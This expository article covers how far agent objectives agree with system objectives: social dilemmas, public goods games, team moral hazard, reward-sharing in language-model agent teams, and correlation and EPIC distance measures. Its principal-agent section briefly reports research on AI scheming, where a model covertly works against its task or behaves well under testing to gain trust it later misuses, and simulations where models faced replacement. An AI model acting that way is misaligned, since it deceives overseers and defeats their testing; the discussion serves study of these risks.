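# Measuring how far an AI agent's objective agrees with a system-wide objective, and what the agreement does for cooperation

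## Agents, their objectives and the objective of the system

A multi-agent system is a group of decision makers that act in the same environment, so what happens to each depends on what the others do. The decision makers may be robots, trading programs, people, or software agents that run on language models. Each acts to increase some quantity, its agent objective, which engineers usually call a reward and economists a payoff or utility. The system objective is the quantity used to judge the whole system, such as the scientific data that a fleet of rovers sends home or the combined income of everyone who fishes a lake. Objective overlap is the extent to which an agent's objective agrees with the system objective. Researchers in game theory, machine learning and AI safety have tried to measure this overlap because agents can each do well by their own objectives and still produce a poor result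 for the system.

### Joint actions and equilibria

In game theory, a game has a set of agents, each with a list of possible actions. A joint action is one choice by every agent, and every joint action gives each agent a payoff. Agents may also randomise their choices, in which case they act to increase their expected payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the parts of a game with their equivalents in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

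The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small case. Two agents each cooperate or defect, and the payoffs are as follows, with the row agent's first:

| | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore the row agent's best response in both cases, and also the column agent's, because the game is symmetric. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection, where each agent gets 1. If both agents cooperate,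 either could gain 2 by switching to defection alone. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) call this quantity the deviation gain in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

An equilibrium can be a poor result, and a game can have more than one. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares together are both equilibria. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Garrido-Merchán also warns against treating a Nash equilibrium as a forecast of where learning will end. It is a consistency condition, and outside special classes of games, agents that learn separately are not guaranteed to reach one.

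Games differ in how the agents' payoffs relate to one another. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same payoff. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. All other games are called general-sum, including the prisoner's dilemma and most systems whose agents have different owners.

Agents whose objectives fully overlap have no motive for conflict, but they can still fail to coordinate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 and gave both the goal of clearing the road for an emergency vehicle. One copy had learned the American practice of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning.

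### Where the system objective comes from

Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is clearly a bad result because both agents do worse than under mutual cooperation. Most comparisons between outcomes are less clear-cut and need an explicit system objective, which must come from either a designer or the agents' own payoffs.

In engineering, the older case is the one in which a designer sets the agents' objectives. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, describe large systems with little or no central control, such as constellations of satellites, planetary rovers or the routers of a communication network. A "world utility" measures how well the whole system behaves, and each agent learns to increase a "private utility" that the designer assigns to it. The designer has to find private utilities such that agents that score well on them also produce a high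 world utility. The designer can choose these freely because the agents have no prior objectives.

Teams of language-model agents have brought this problem back. Kimi, the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, published the reward for an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and passes the parts to as many as 100 sub-agents:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

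The last term rewards success at the task, which is the system objective. The first rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because orchestrators in training tended to do everything themselves. The second rewards completed sub-tasks, because an orchestrator rewarded just for starting sub-agents may start many that serve no purpose. The designers lower both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so the agent objective deliberately differs from the system objective at first and matches it by the end.

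Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the published schemes for dividing reward among agents into eight families, including a single reward for the whole team, separate rewards for each agent or role, rewards for individual tool calls, and mixtures. Mixtures were the most common in the survey, and designers had set the weights by hand in all of them. Each scheme has its own failure mode. Agents rewarded for successful tool calls make redundant calls. A shared team reward gives every agent the system objective directly, but a sub-agent can contribute almost nothing and still receive equal credit.

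In the other case the agents have their own objectives, and the usual system objective is their welfare, measured as the sum or average of all payoffs. Hammond and colleagues note that "welfare" here is a technical term for how far a group of agents achieve their objectives, and makes no claim about wellbeing. They expect agents to have common goals mainly where one person or organisation deploys several of them for a joint task. Agents that act for different people will usually have mixed motives.

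*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a small example of such agents, in which two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. The average payoff is highest, at 4, when they take different roads. The passengers may value the routes differently from the cars, in which case anyone judging the system must first decide whose welfare to count.

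Adding up payoffs also assumes that their units are comparable. Multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change its preferences or choices, but it can change which joint action is best for the group. If the row agent's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by ten, the highest total becomes 50, when that agent defects and the other cooperates, compared with 33 for mutual cooperation. In this sense, an outsider chooses the measure of welfare, just as a designer chooses an objective. Wolpert and Tumer similarly note that market economies have no built-in world utility, though an outside observer may define it as gross domestic product.

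The distinction matters for measurement because an agent's own payoff is one of the terms in the welfare sum, whereas a designer's objective may have no connection with the agents' rewards. It also affects the remedy. A designer who finds a gap can rewrite the reward, but a government facing firms with their own aims has to use laws and penalties, such as antitrust rules. Many real agents fall between these two cases, and Hao and colleagues write such an agent's objective as a blend, with weight α on a private payoff and 1 − α on a shared one.

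### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by making a choice that leaves the group worse off. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) breaks this into three conditions: the group total is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects; each agent may be better off if it defects; and all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The prisoner's dilemma meets all three. Its total is 6 when both agents cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both do. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation adds 1 to the total but loses 2 itself if the other agent cooperates, and adds 3 but loses 1 if the other agent defects.

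Under another definition, given in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), a dilemma exists when the best achievable total payoff exceeds the total at the Nash equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that this assumes a single equilibrium, which many games lack, and then uses the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare under self-interested play, usually at the worst equilibrium.

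The definitions do not always classify the same games as dilemmas. The motorway is each car's best response whatever the other does, so both cars take it and earn a total of 6, when splitting up would have earned 8. This is a dilemma by the price of anarchy but not by the three conditions, because two cars that both gave way and took the beach road would earn nothing.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) distinguishes strict from partial social dilemmas. In a strict dilemma, such as the prisoner's dilemma, universal defection is the only equilibrium and gives the lowest welfare. In a partial dilemma, an agent gains by defecting only against some choices of the others. In the stag hunt, for example, a hunter does better hunting hares only if the other hunter does too. Under the paper's definition, the choice of welfare metric also affects which games count as social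 dilemmas. If welfare is the worst-off agent's payoff instead of the sum, cooperating with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma lowers welfare from 1 to 0, so the first of the three conditions fails.

### A public goods game with four agents

The public goods game extends the same conflict to larger groups. Four agents each hold 1 unit, and each either contributes it to a common pot or keeps it. The contents of the pot double, and all four agents take equal shares, whether they contributed or not. Let $c_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ contributes and 0 if it does not. Its payoff and the welfare of the group are then

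$$u_i = 1 - c_i + 0.5\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4), \qquad W = 4 + (c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

There are sixteen joint actions, but the payoffs depend only on how many agents contribute and on whether the agent in question is among them:

| Contributors | Payoff of a contributor | Payoff of a non-contributor | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
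| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets 0.5 back. The other three agents receive 0.5 each, so the group gains 1. Welfare rises from 4 when nobody contributes to 8 when everybody does, but in equilibrium nobody contributes, because each agent does better by keeping its unit. The agents' interests conflict with the group's only because the multiplier is between 1 and the number of agents. Contributions would reduce welfare if the multiplier were below 1, and a contributor would get back more than it put in if it were above 4. The arithmetic is simpler than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a contribution always lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises welfare by 1, whatever the others do.

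Groups of four with doubled contributions are common in laboratory experiments. *Neural traits characterize unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators, and noncooperators in group‐based cooperation* calls doubling "the most classical and widely used multiplier". In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, Cone and Rand (2014) ran this version with 751 online workers in the United States, who each had 40 cents and could contribute any part of it in steps of 2 cents. If all four members of a group gave everything, each earned 80 cents. If one member gave nothing and the other three gave everything, the free-rider earned 100 cents and the others earned 60 each. These payoffs are the table's 2, 2.5 and 1.5 multiplied by 40 cents. Afterwards, 9 percent of the participants answered wrongly when asked which contribution earned the most for the group,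 and 27 percent did when asked which earned the most for themselves.

### Why one agent can have several alignment scores

An agent's measured alignment depends on which outcomes are compared, even when both its objective and the system's are fully specified. In the public goods game, whenever another agent contributes, a given agent's payoff and welfare both rise. When the agent itself contributes, welfare rises but its own payoff falls. Comparing the two objectives across all sixteen joint actions will therefore show some agreement, but comparing them only across the agent's own choices will show none.

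Correlation and distance compare objectives over the whole set of outcomes, which requires deciding what that set includes and how much weight each outcome gets. Sourbut and colleagues include even outcomes that self-interested agents would never reach, arguing that the result of a game does not change whether two sets of preferences agree. This is reasonable for a measure of preferences, but less helpful to a designer who wants to know what the agents will do, because much of the agreement may be about outcomes that never occur.

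One way to measure agreement is to hold the other agents fixed and check whether changes in one agent's behaviour move its own objective and the system's in the same direction. This resembles the situation of a learning agent, which can adjust only its own behaviour.

A further approach measures the gap by how much of the group's welfare must be added to an agent's payoff, or how much of its reward the agent must share, before cooperation becomes worthwhile. The amount depends on what counts as success. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* requires the best group result to be dominant, meaning that each agent's part in it is its best choice whatever the others do. The selfishness level, an earlier measure of this type, requires only that a best group result be an equilibrium.

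All of these need the agent's objective as an input. Often nobody knows it, and an observer has to infer it from what the agent does. People in public goods experiments regularly contribute money they could have kept, and Deng and Chu (2011), in *Action Being Character*, take this as a sign that people pursue more than cash payoffs. They give each player a "character", a weighting between the group's benefit and the player's advantage over the others. But more than a quarter of Cone and Rand's participants did not know which choice paid them the most, so a contribution can result from a mistake as well as from a preference.

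## How a gap between objectives produces free-riding and defection

A self-interested agent weighs what an action brings it against what the action costs it, and ignores the effect on everyone else. In the public goods game, let $k$ be the multiplier and $n$ the number of agents. One unit in the pot becomes $k$ units, which all $n$ agents divide equally, so a contributor gives up 1 and gets back $k/n$. The other agents receive the remaining $k - k/n$ between them. A contribution therefore has these effects:

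$$\text{change in own payoff} = \frac{k}{n} - 1, \qquad \text{change in welfare} = k - 1.$$

The agent contributes only if the multiplier $k$ divided by the number of agents $n$ exceeds 1, but the group gains from a contribution whenever $k$ exceeds 1. With four agents and a multiplier of 2, an agent that contributes one unit loses 0.5, while total welfare rises by 1.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) gives the same condition for any effort in which an agent gives up $\kappa$ to raise the group's output by $\Delta Y$ and receives a share $\alpha$ of the increase. The group gains if $\Delta Y > \kappa$, but the agent gains only if $\alpha\,\Delta Y > \kappa$. In the four-agent game, $\Delta Y$ is 2, $\kappa$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is one quarter. Each agent would need to receive more than half of what its contribution produces to gain from contributing, and four agents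 can't all receive that much.

### The effect of group size

If the multiplier stays at 2 while the group grows, each contributor's own return shrinks:

| Agents | Own return on 1 unit | Change in own payoff | Gain to all others | Change in welfare | Welfare lost if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1 | 10 |
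| 100 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 1.98 | 1 | 100 |

In a group of two, agents are indifferent between contributing and keeping their units. In a group of 100, a contributor gets back only 2 percent of what it put in, although the contribution is worth just as much to the group. Apt and Schäfer (2011) likewise conclude in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of players and falls as the multiplier rises. They note that experimental economists have observed both effects.

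Because other experiments held something else fixed, they found larger groups to be more cooperative. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, ran an online public goods game with groups of four and forty, and found that players in the large groups contributed more. They kept each contributor's own return at one half, so the multiplier was 2 in the small groups and 20 in the large ones. A player who gave the full 10 cents lost 5 cents in either case, but the group gained 10 cents in the small groups and $1.90 in the large ones.

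Their other experiment was a prisoner's dilemma in which a player could pay 10 cents to have 30 cents split among all the other players. Cooperation was lower with eleven players than with two. In this game, the cooperating player's loss and the group's gain are the same at both sizes, but each recipient gets less in the larger group.

The private loss from cooperating did not depend on group size in either experiment, so the marginal condition predicts no cooperation at any size. The players must have responded to more than their own payoffs. Giving some weight to total welfare would explain why cooperation rose with group size in the public goods game, but not why it fell in the prisoner's dilemma. Barcelo and Capraro show that adding a dislike of unequal outcomes to the model can explain both.

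*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* trained software agents, each learning only from its own rewards, in Commons Harvest, a simulated orchard with six patches of apple trees. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain in the patch, and a patch picked bare never recovers. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, it collapsed because the agents quickly picked all the apples.

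The paper attributes the collapse to the marginal condition. An agent that picks an apple gets all of it, but all the agents share the loss from slower regrowth, so the picker's share of that loss shrinks with each agent added. Crowding may also have contributed, since more agents on the same patches can strip them faster even if none becomes greedier.

### Free-riding, taking and lazy agents

Over-harvesting changes payoffs in the same way as refusing to contribute. Suppose the pot in the four-agent game starts with all 4 units, and each agent may take 1 out before the pot doubles. An agent that takes a unit gains 1 but loses 0.5 from its own share of the pot, and it reduces each other agent's share by 0.5. Keeping a unit in the original game has the same effects.

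The two games differ in what happens when an agent does nothing. In the original game, an idle agent is a free-rider, and if all four are idle, welfare is 4. In the version where agents take from the pot, idleness does no harm, and four idle agents reach the maximum of 8. A designer can therefore prevent taking by restricting what agents can do, for example with a quota on apples, but restrictions cannot make a free-rider contribute.

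A third failure can look like free-riding even though the agent's objective is the system objective. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) calls it the "lazy agent" problem. The paper found that when two agents learned from a single team reward, one might do all the work while the other did almost nothing. It gives the example of two football players who are rewarded for the number of goals their team scores. Once one player becomes the better shot, the team usually does worse when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

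The lazy agent has no incentive to shirk. If it learned to do its part, it would raise its own reward along with the team's, whereas a free-rider in the four-agent game would lose 0.5 by contributing. But the lazy agent's reward gives it little information about its own effort. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) attributes the problem to agents' inability to work out their own contribution to a joint reward. Agents also struggle to tell a teammate's experiments from random changes in the environment.

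The larger the team, the harder it is for an agent to learn that its contributions help. Suppose each agent's reward is total welfare, each contribution adds 1 to that reward, and each of the other agents contributes at random half of the time. With four agents, the other three make the reward vary with a standard deviation of about 0.87, so an agent can easily detect the effect of its own contribution after a few rounds. With 100 agents, the standard deviation is about 5, and detecting the effect takes many more rounds.

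As a remedy, Sunehag and colleagues trained a network that splits the estimated value of the team's situation into a sum of parts, one for each agent, each based on what that agent has observed. In two-player maze tasks, agents trained this way consistently beat both independent learners and a single central controller. Another approach rewards each agent for the difference it makes to the system objective.

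Free-riding also occurs in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair of agents in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. The reward depended only on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank output or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to a given step and recorded how much the next step changed. The reasoning agent's influence had fallen well below the planner's, and the pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, had dropped from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it.

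The researchers traced part of the cause to the training formula, which divided each exchange's learning signal by its number of turns. When a short and a long exchange earned the same reward, training reinforced the short one more strongly, and exchanges with a lazy agent tended to be short. So the official reward matched the system objective, but the quantity that training increased did not quite match it. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. The full method, which also gave credit for each step's influence and for useful restarts, scored 78.4.

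Free-riding and lazy agents need different remedies, although Zhang's survey of reward schemes lists them as a single failure. A larger share of the joint reward would give a free-rider a reason to contribute. A lazy agent may already receive the full team reward, but it lacks a signal that separates its own effect from its teammates'.

### Holmstrom's result on shared output

The economist Bengt Holmstrom proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that neither equal division nor any other sharing rule can give everyone the right incentive if individual effort is hidden and the members divide the whole output among themselves. Moral hazard is economists' term for the problem that arises when an agent's costly effort is hard for others to observe.

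The four-agent game shows why. The pot pays out 8 if everyone contributes and 6 if any one agent holds back. Holding back saves an agent 1, so its pay must fall by at least 1 to deter it. The payout is 6 whoever holds back, so the rule must cut every agent's pay by at least 1, or at least 4 in total. But the agents divide the whole payout between them, so their combined pay falls by only 2. Under any rule for dividing the pot, then, at least one agent gains by holding back.

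In this game a multiplier of 4 or more would remove the obstacle, because the fall in the payout would then cover all four cuts. Holmstrom's theorem is more general, since his agents can vary their effort by any amount. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof. Let $x$ be the team's output, $a_i$ agent $i$'s effort, $v_i(a_i)$ the cost of that effort and $s_i(x)$ the agent's pay. Effort is efficient for the team when the last bit of it adds as much output as it costs:

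$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

The agent itself stops when the last bit of effort adds as much to its pay as it costs:

$$s_i'(x)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial a_i} = v_i'(a_i).$$

Both equations hold only if $s_i'(x) = 1$, so the agent must receive all of any extra output. Two or more members cannot each receive all of it when their pay adds up to the output. In terms of the public goods game, the last bit of efficient effort has a multiplier of exactly 1, so even a team of two is too large. This derivation assumes that pay varies smoothly with output, but Border's full proof also covers pay rules with sudden jumps, by the same reasoning about cutting everyone's pay.

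Holmstrom's solution drops the requirement that the members receive the whole output. Suppose each of the four agents receives 2 if the pot's output is 8, and nothing if it is less. An agent that holds back while the others contribute saves 1 and loses 2, so full contribution is now an equilibrium. Output falls by only 2 but the members' total pay falls by 8, which is more than enough to deter all four of them. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose its unit and get nothing back. The new rule in effect turns the public goods game into a stag hunt, in which the agents still have to coordinate on the better equilibrium.

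Someone must also be willing to carry out the threat. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that after a shortfall all the members would prefer to cancel the contract and share what is left. They can prevent this by promising the forfeited output to an outsider, known as a budget breaker, who will then insist on the contract. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms with outside owners over partnerships that distribute everything among their members. But Rasmusen notes that the outsider profits when output falls short and so has an interest in a shortfall.

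The threat also works badly when luck affects output, because a team that did everything right could lose all its pay. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* concludes that uncertain output may require smaller teams than would otherwise be efficient. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only joint output.

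The impossibility result has exceptions. Rasmusen showed that a team whose members dislike risk can divide all its output and still deter shirking by holding a lottery whenever output falls short. In one version, the lottery picks one member at random to get everything, and all the others pay a fine. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a rule that divides all the output and still produces efficient effort also generally exists when there are enough separate measures of output. Under the paper's formula, two measures are enough for four agents who each make one effort decision.

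*Incentives, Team Production, Transaction Costs and the Optimal Contract* analysed the payroll of a copper mine that paid bonuses to teams of workers. It attributed two-thirds of the scheme's inefficiency to incentives and free-riding within teams, and the rest to the simple form of the bonus.

### Language-model systems as principal-agent problems

A principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates work to an agent but cannot see everything the agent knows or does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that this problem arises in systems where a person or a supervising model assigns tasks to language-model agents. The paper calls the difference between what the principal wanted and what the system does "agency loss".

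In their example of a remedy, a gold miner's find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The mine's owner cannot see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner expects to make $1,000. If the owner adds a $100 bonus only for the larger find, hard work becomes worthwhile for the miner and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

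Besides hidden effort, the theory covers hidden information about what kind of agent the principal has, which economists call adverse selection. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives an example from professional cycling, where riders' fitness varies greatly over a three-week race and each rider has private information about it. Rauba and colleagues apply the distinction to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. They treat a model that secretly works against its task as a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well in testing to gain trust it plans to misuse later as a case of adverse selection.

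The argument assumes that sub-agents have relevant information their principal lacks, that monitoring them takes significant resources, that their goals differ from the principal's, and that they act to increase some utility. The first two assumptions are easy to accept for most current systems. A sub-agent reads documents and produces intermediate work that the supervisor never sees, and a supervisor that checked everything would save little work by delegating. Rauba and colleagues add that even an observer with full access to a model's computation may be unable to interpret some of it.

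The assumptions about goals and utility are more doubtful. The paper's evidence that goals diverge comes largely from simulations in which models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, and these do not show how often ordinary sub-agents have goals of their own. The paper treats language models as utility maximisers because developers train them to optimise objective functions. But a model trained on one objective will not necessarily respond to a bonus offered later. In Malenfant's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped making an effort for another agent very close to the point where the effort no longer left Sol itself better off, whereas Fable 5 nearly always made the effort, even when it understood that it would lose by it. Rauba and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be.

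The framework fits better when the agent is a business that sells the use of language models, because a business responds to payment. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models a client who sees the quality of the finished work but not which model or how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the seller used. Paying per token would reward padding, so the client pays the seller a share $\alpha$ of the value of the result. The seller adds tokens until its share of the extra quality from one more token equals that token's cost, which is the same marginal condition as before.

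For a given model, let $\tau$ be the lowest share at which the seller would spend any tokens at all. If $M$ is the best quality the model can reach, Sreenivas and Larson find that the resulting quality $q$ and the client's most profitable share $\alpha^*$ are

$$q = M\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha^* = \sqrt{\tau}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.04, the client does best to offer a 20 percent share, and quality reaches 80 percent of the maximum. A seller that kept the whole value of its work would raise quality to 96 percent, the efficient level. The client could get closer to that level by paying more, but the extra quality would be worth less to it than the extra payment, so even its best contract leaves part of the gap in place. When the seller can also choose between models, it may switch from a cheap model to a better one at some higher share. In simulations based on the measured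 performance of open-weight models, clients and sellers that used simple learning algorithms came close to these predictions.

### Cooperation without shared objectives

Contracts like these change what an agent earns without changing what it wants. Agents with no concern for one another can also cooperate because they will meet again or because others can punish them. This is the main objection to treating objective overlap as the key to cooperation, since the size of the gap may then be a poor predictor of how agents will behave.

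Repeated play shows how strong the objection is. Suppose the four agents play the public goods game round after round, and everyone contributes until someone fails to, after which nobody contributes again. An agent that holds back gains 0.5 in that round, since it gets 2.5 instead of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2. If $\delta$ is the probability that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so holding back does not pay as long as

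$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

With 100 agents, the immediate gain is 0.98, and $\delta$ must be at least about 0.49. Purely selfish agents can therefore sustain full cooperation in a large group if the game is likely enough to continue. They can also sustain cooperation that harms people outside the group, as when competing firms keep to an agreed price.

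The threat works only if the agents care about future rounds. If they know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to contribute in it. They then lose nothing by holding back in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. The agents must also be able to notice when someone holds back. In the example they can tell from the total, but if chance affects the total, bad luck can end cooperation even when every agent contributed.

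Sanctions aimed at individuals avoid that problem but need better information. A fine of more than 0.5 would make every agent in the four-agent game contribute, if someone could identify the non-contributors and collect the money. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2011) notes that group interactions tend to make defectors harder to trace, although in its simulations on a grid very large groups could also favour cooperation. Punishment also has a cost. If the punisher bears it and the whole group benefits, each agent would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

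A contract can tie payments to the agents' exact actions, but only if someone can verify those actions and enforce the terms. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* notes that such payments become complicated in longer games, because the agents must specify a transfer for every combination of actions in every situation.

Objective overlap matters most where these conditions fail. A sub-agent that exists for a single task cannot lose the benefits of later cooperation, and if its supervisor reads only the final answer, nobody sees how much effort went into it. Punishment also does little good after irreversible damage, such as the loss of the last apple in a patch. In such cases, whether the agent contributes depends largely on its own objective. Agents that deal with one another for years, keep good records and can enforce agreements may cooperate well despite very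 different objectives, in which case a low overlap score would predict their behavior poorly.

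## Correlation and distance between two objectives

The most familiar overlap score is a correlation. To compute one, list the possible outcomes, give each a probability, and note two numbers for every outcome: the agent's payoff $u$ and the system objective $W$. The payoff correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between them,

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u, W)}{\sigma_u\,\sigma_W},$$

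where $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. It is 1 if the two objectives always rise and fall together in fixed proportion, −1 if one always falls in fixed proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The probabilities are part of the definition.

### Payoff correlation in the two example games

Suppose each agent in the four-agent public goods game contributes with probability one half, independently of the others, so that all sixteen joint actions are equally likely. An agent's payoff then has a standard deviation of 0.5, welfare has a standard deviation of 1, and their covariance is 0.25. The payoff correlation is therefore 0.5. For $n$ agents and a multiplier $k$ above 1, it is

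$$r = \frac{k-1}{\sqrt{k^2 - 2k + n}}.$$

With a multiplier of 2, this simplifies to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The correlation falls from 0.71 with two agents to 0.1 with 100, which fits the stronger temptation to free-ride in larger groups. But the correlation stops matching that temptation once the multiplier changes too. In Barcelo and Capraro's public goods experiment, contributing cost a player the same in groups of four and forty, yet the correlation under independent random contributions is 0.5 for the small groups and 0.95 for the large ones.

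The value of $r$ above which an agent gains from contributing rises with the number of agents, $n$. An agent gains once $k$ exceeds $n$, and at $k = n$ the correlation is $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.71 for two agents, 0.87 for four and 0.99 for forty.

The score of 0.5 also overstates how much the four agents have in common, because each agent's payoff is part of the welfare sum. The payoffs of any two agents in this game are uncorrelated. When one of the two contributes, it loses and the other gains, but when either of the remaining agents contributes, both gain. These effects on the correlation cancel exactly. If four people each bet the same amount on their own coin toss, each person's winnings would also have a correlation of 0.5 with the group's total.

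In the prisoner's dilemma, if the four joint actions are equally likely, a player's payoff has a correlation of about 0.39 with the sum of the two payoffs and about −0.69 with the other player's payoff. The same game, in which defection is always the better choice for each player, can therefore suggest mild agreement or strong conflict, depending on whether the player's payoff is compared with the sum or with the other player's payoff.

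Adding a constant to either objective, or multiplying either by a positive number, does not change their correlation. But rescaling one agent's payoffs changes total welfare, and therefore every agent's correlation with it. Multiplying the row player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten raises that player's correlation with total welfare from 0.39 to more than 0.99 and lowers the column player's to −0.64.

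The usual remedy is to normalise each agent's payoffs, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation before adding them up. Sourbut and colleagues' measures of individual and collective alignment use a similar rescaling. Normalising makes the score independent of the units, but it also gives an agent with little at stake as much weight as one with a lot at stake.

### From correlation to distance

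Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they want to know how close a reward function learned from human choices is to the intended one. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this check fails. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

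They propose to compare the reward functions directly. Their EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) converts a correlation into a distance with the formula

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}},$$

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Applied to the earlier figures, the formula puts an agent in the public goods game at a distance of 0.5 from welfare. The two players in the prisoner's dilemma are 0.92 apart. An advantage of a distance is that it obeys the triangle inequality. If a learned reward is within 0.1 of a stand-in, and the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Researchers can therefore pay once for a good stand-in and compare many learned rewards with it.

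Before computing the correlation, EPIC removes differences in reward that cannot affect what an agent should do. The main one is potential shaping. Imagine a robot that gains a point for every metre it moves towards a door and loses a point for every metre it moves away. Ignoring discounting, its total from these points depends only on where it starts and ends, so wandering back and forth earns nothing. In general, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. To cancel it, EPIC replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for taking action $a$ with

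$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are random. Any potential in the original reward reappears in these averages with the opposite sign. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale therefore have a distance of zero.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, which is the reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. The regret is at most

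$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the reward function. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and $K$ accounts for transitions (steps from one state to another) that are more frequent under the optimal policies than in the sample used for the correlation. The bound can be very loose. With three states, two actions, a uniform sample and a discount factor of 0.99, $K$ can be as large as 18, and the factor in front of $D$ can reach 28,800 times $\lVert R\rVert_2$.

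Another difficulty is that EPIC compares rewards on transitions that may never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that such transitions can fall outside a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

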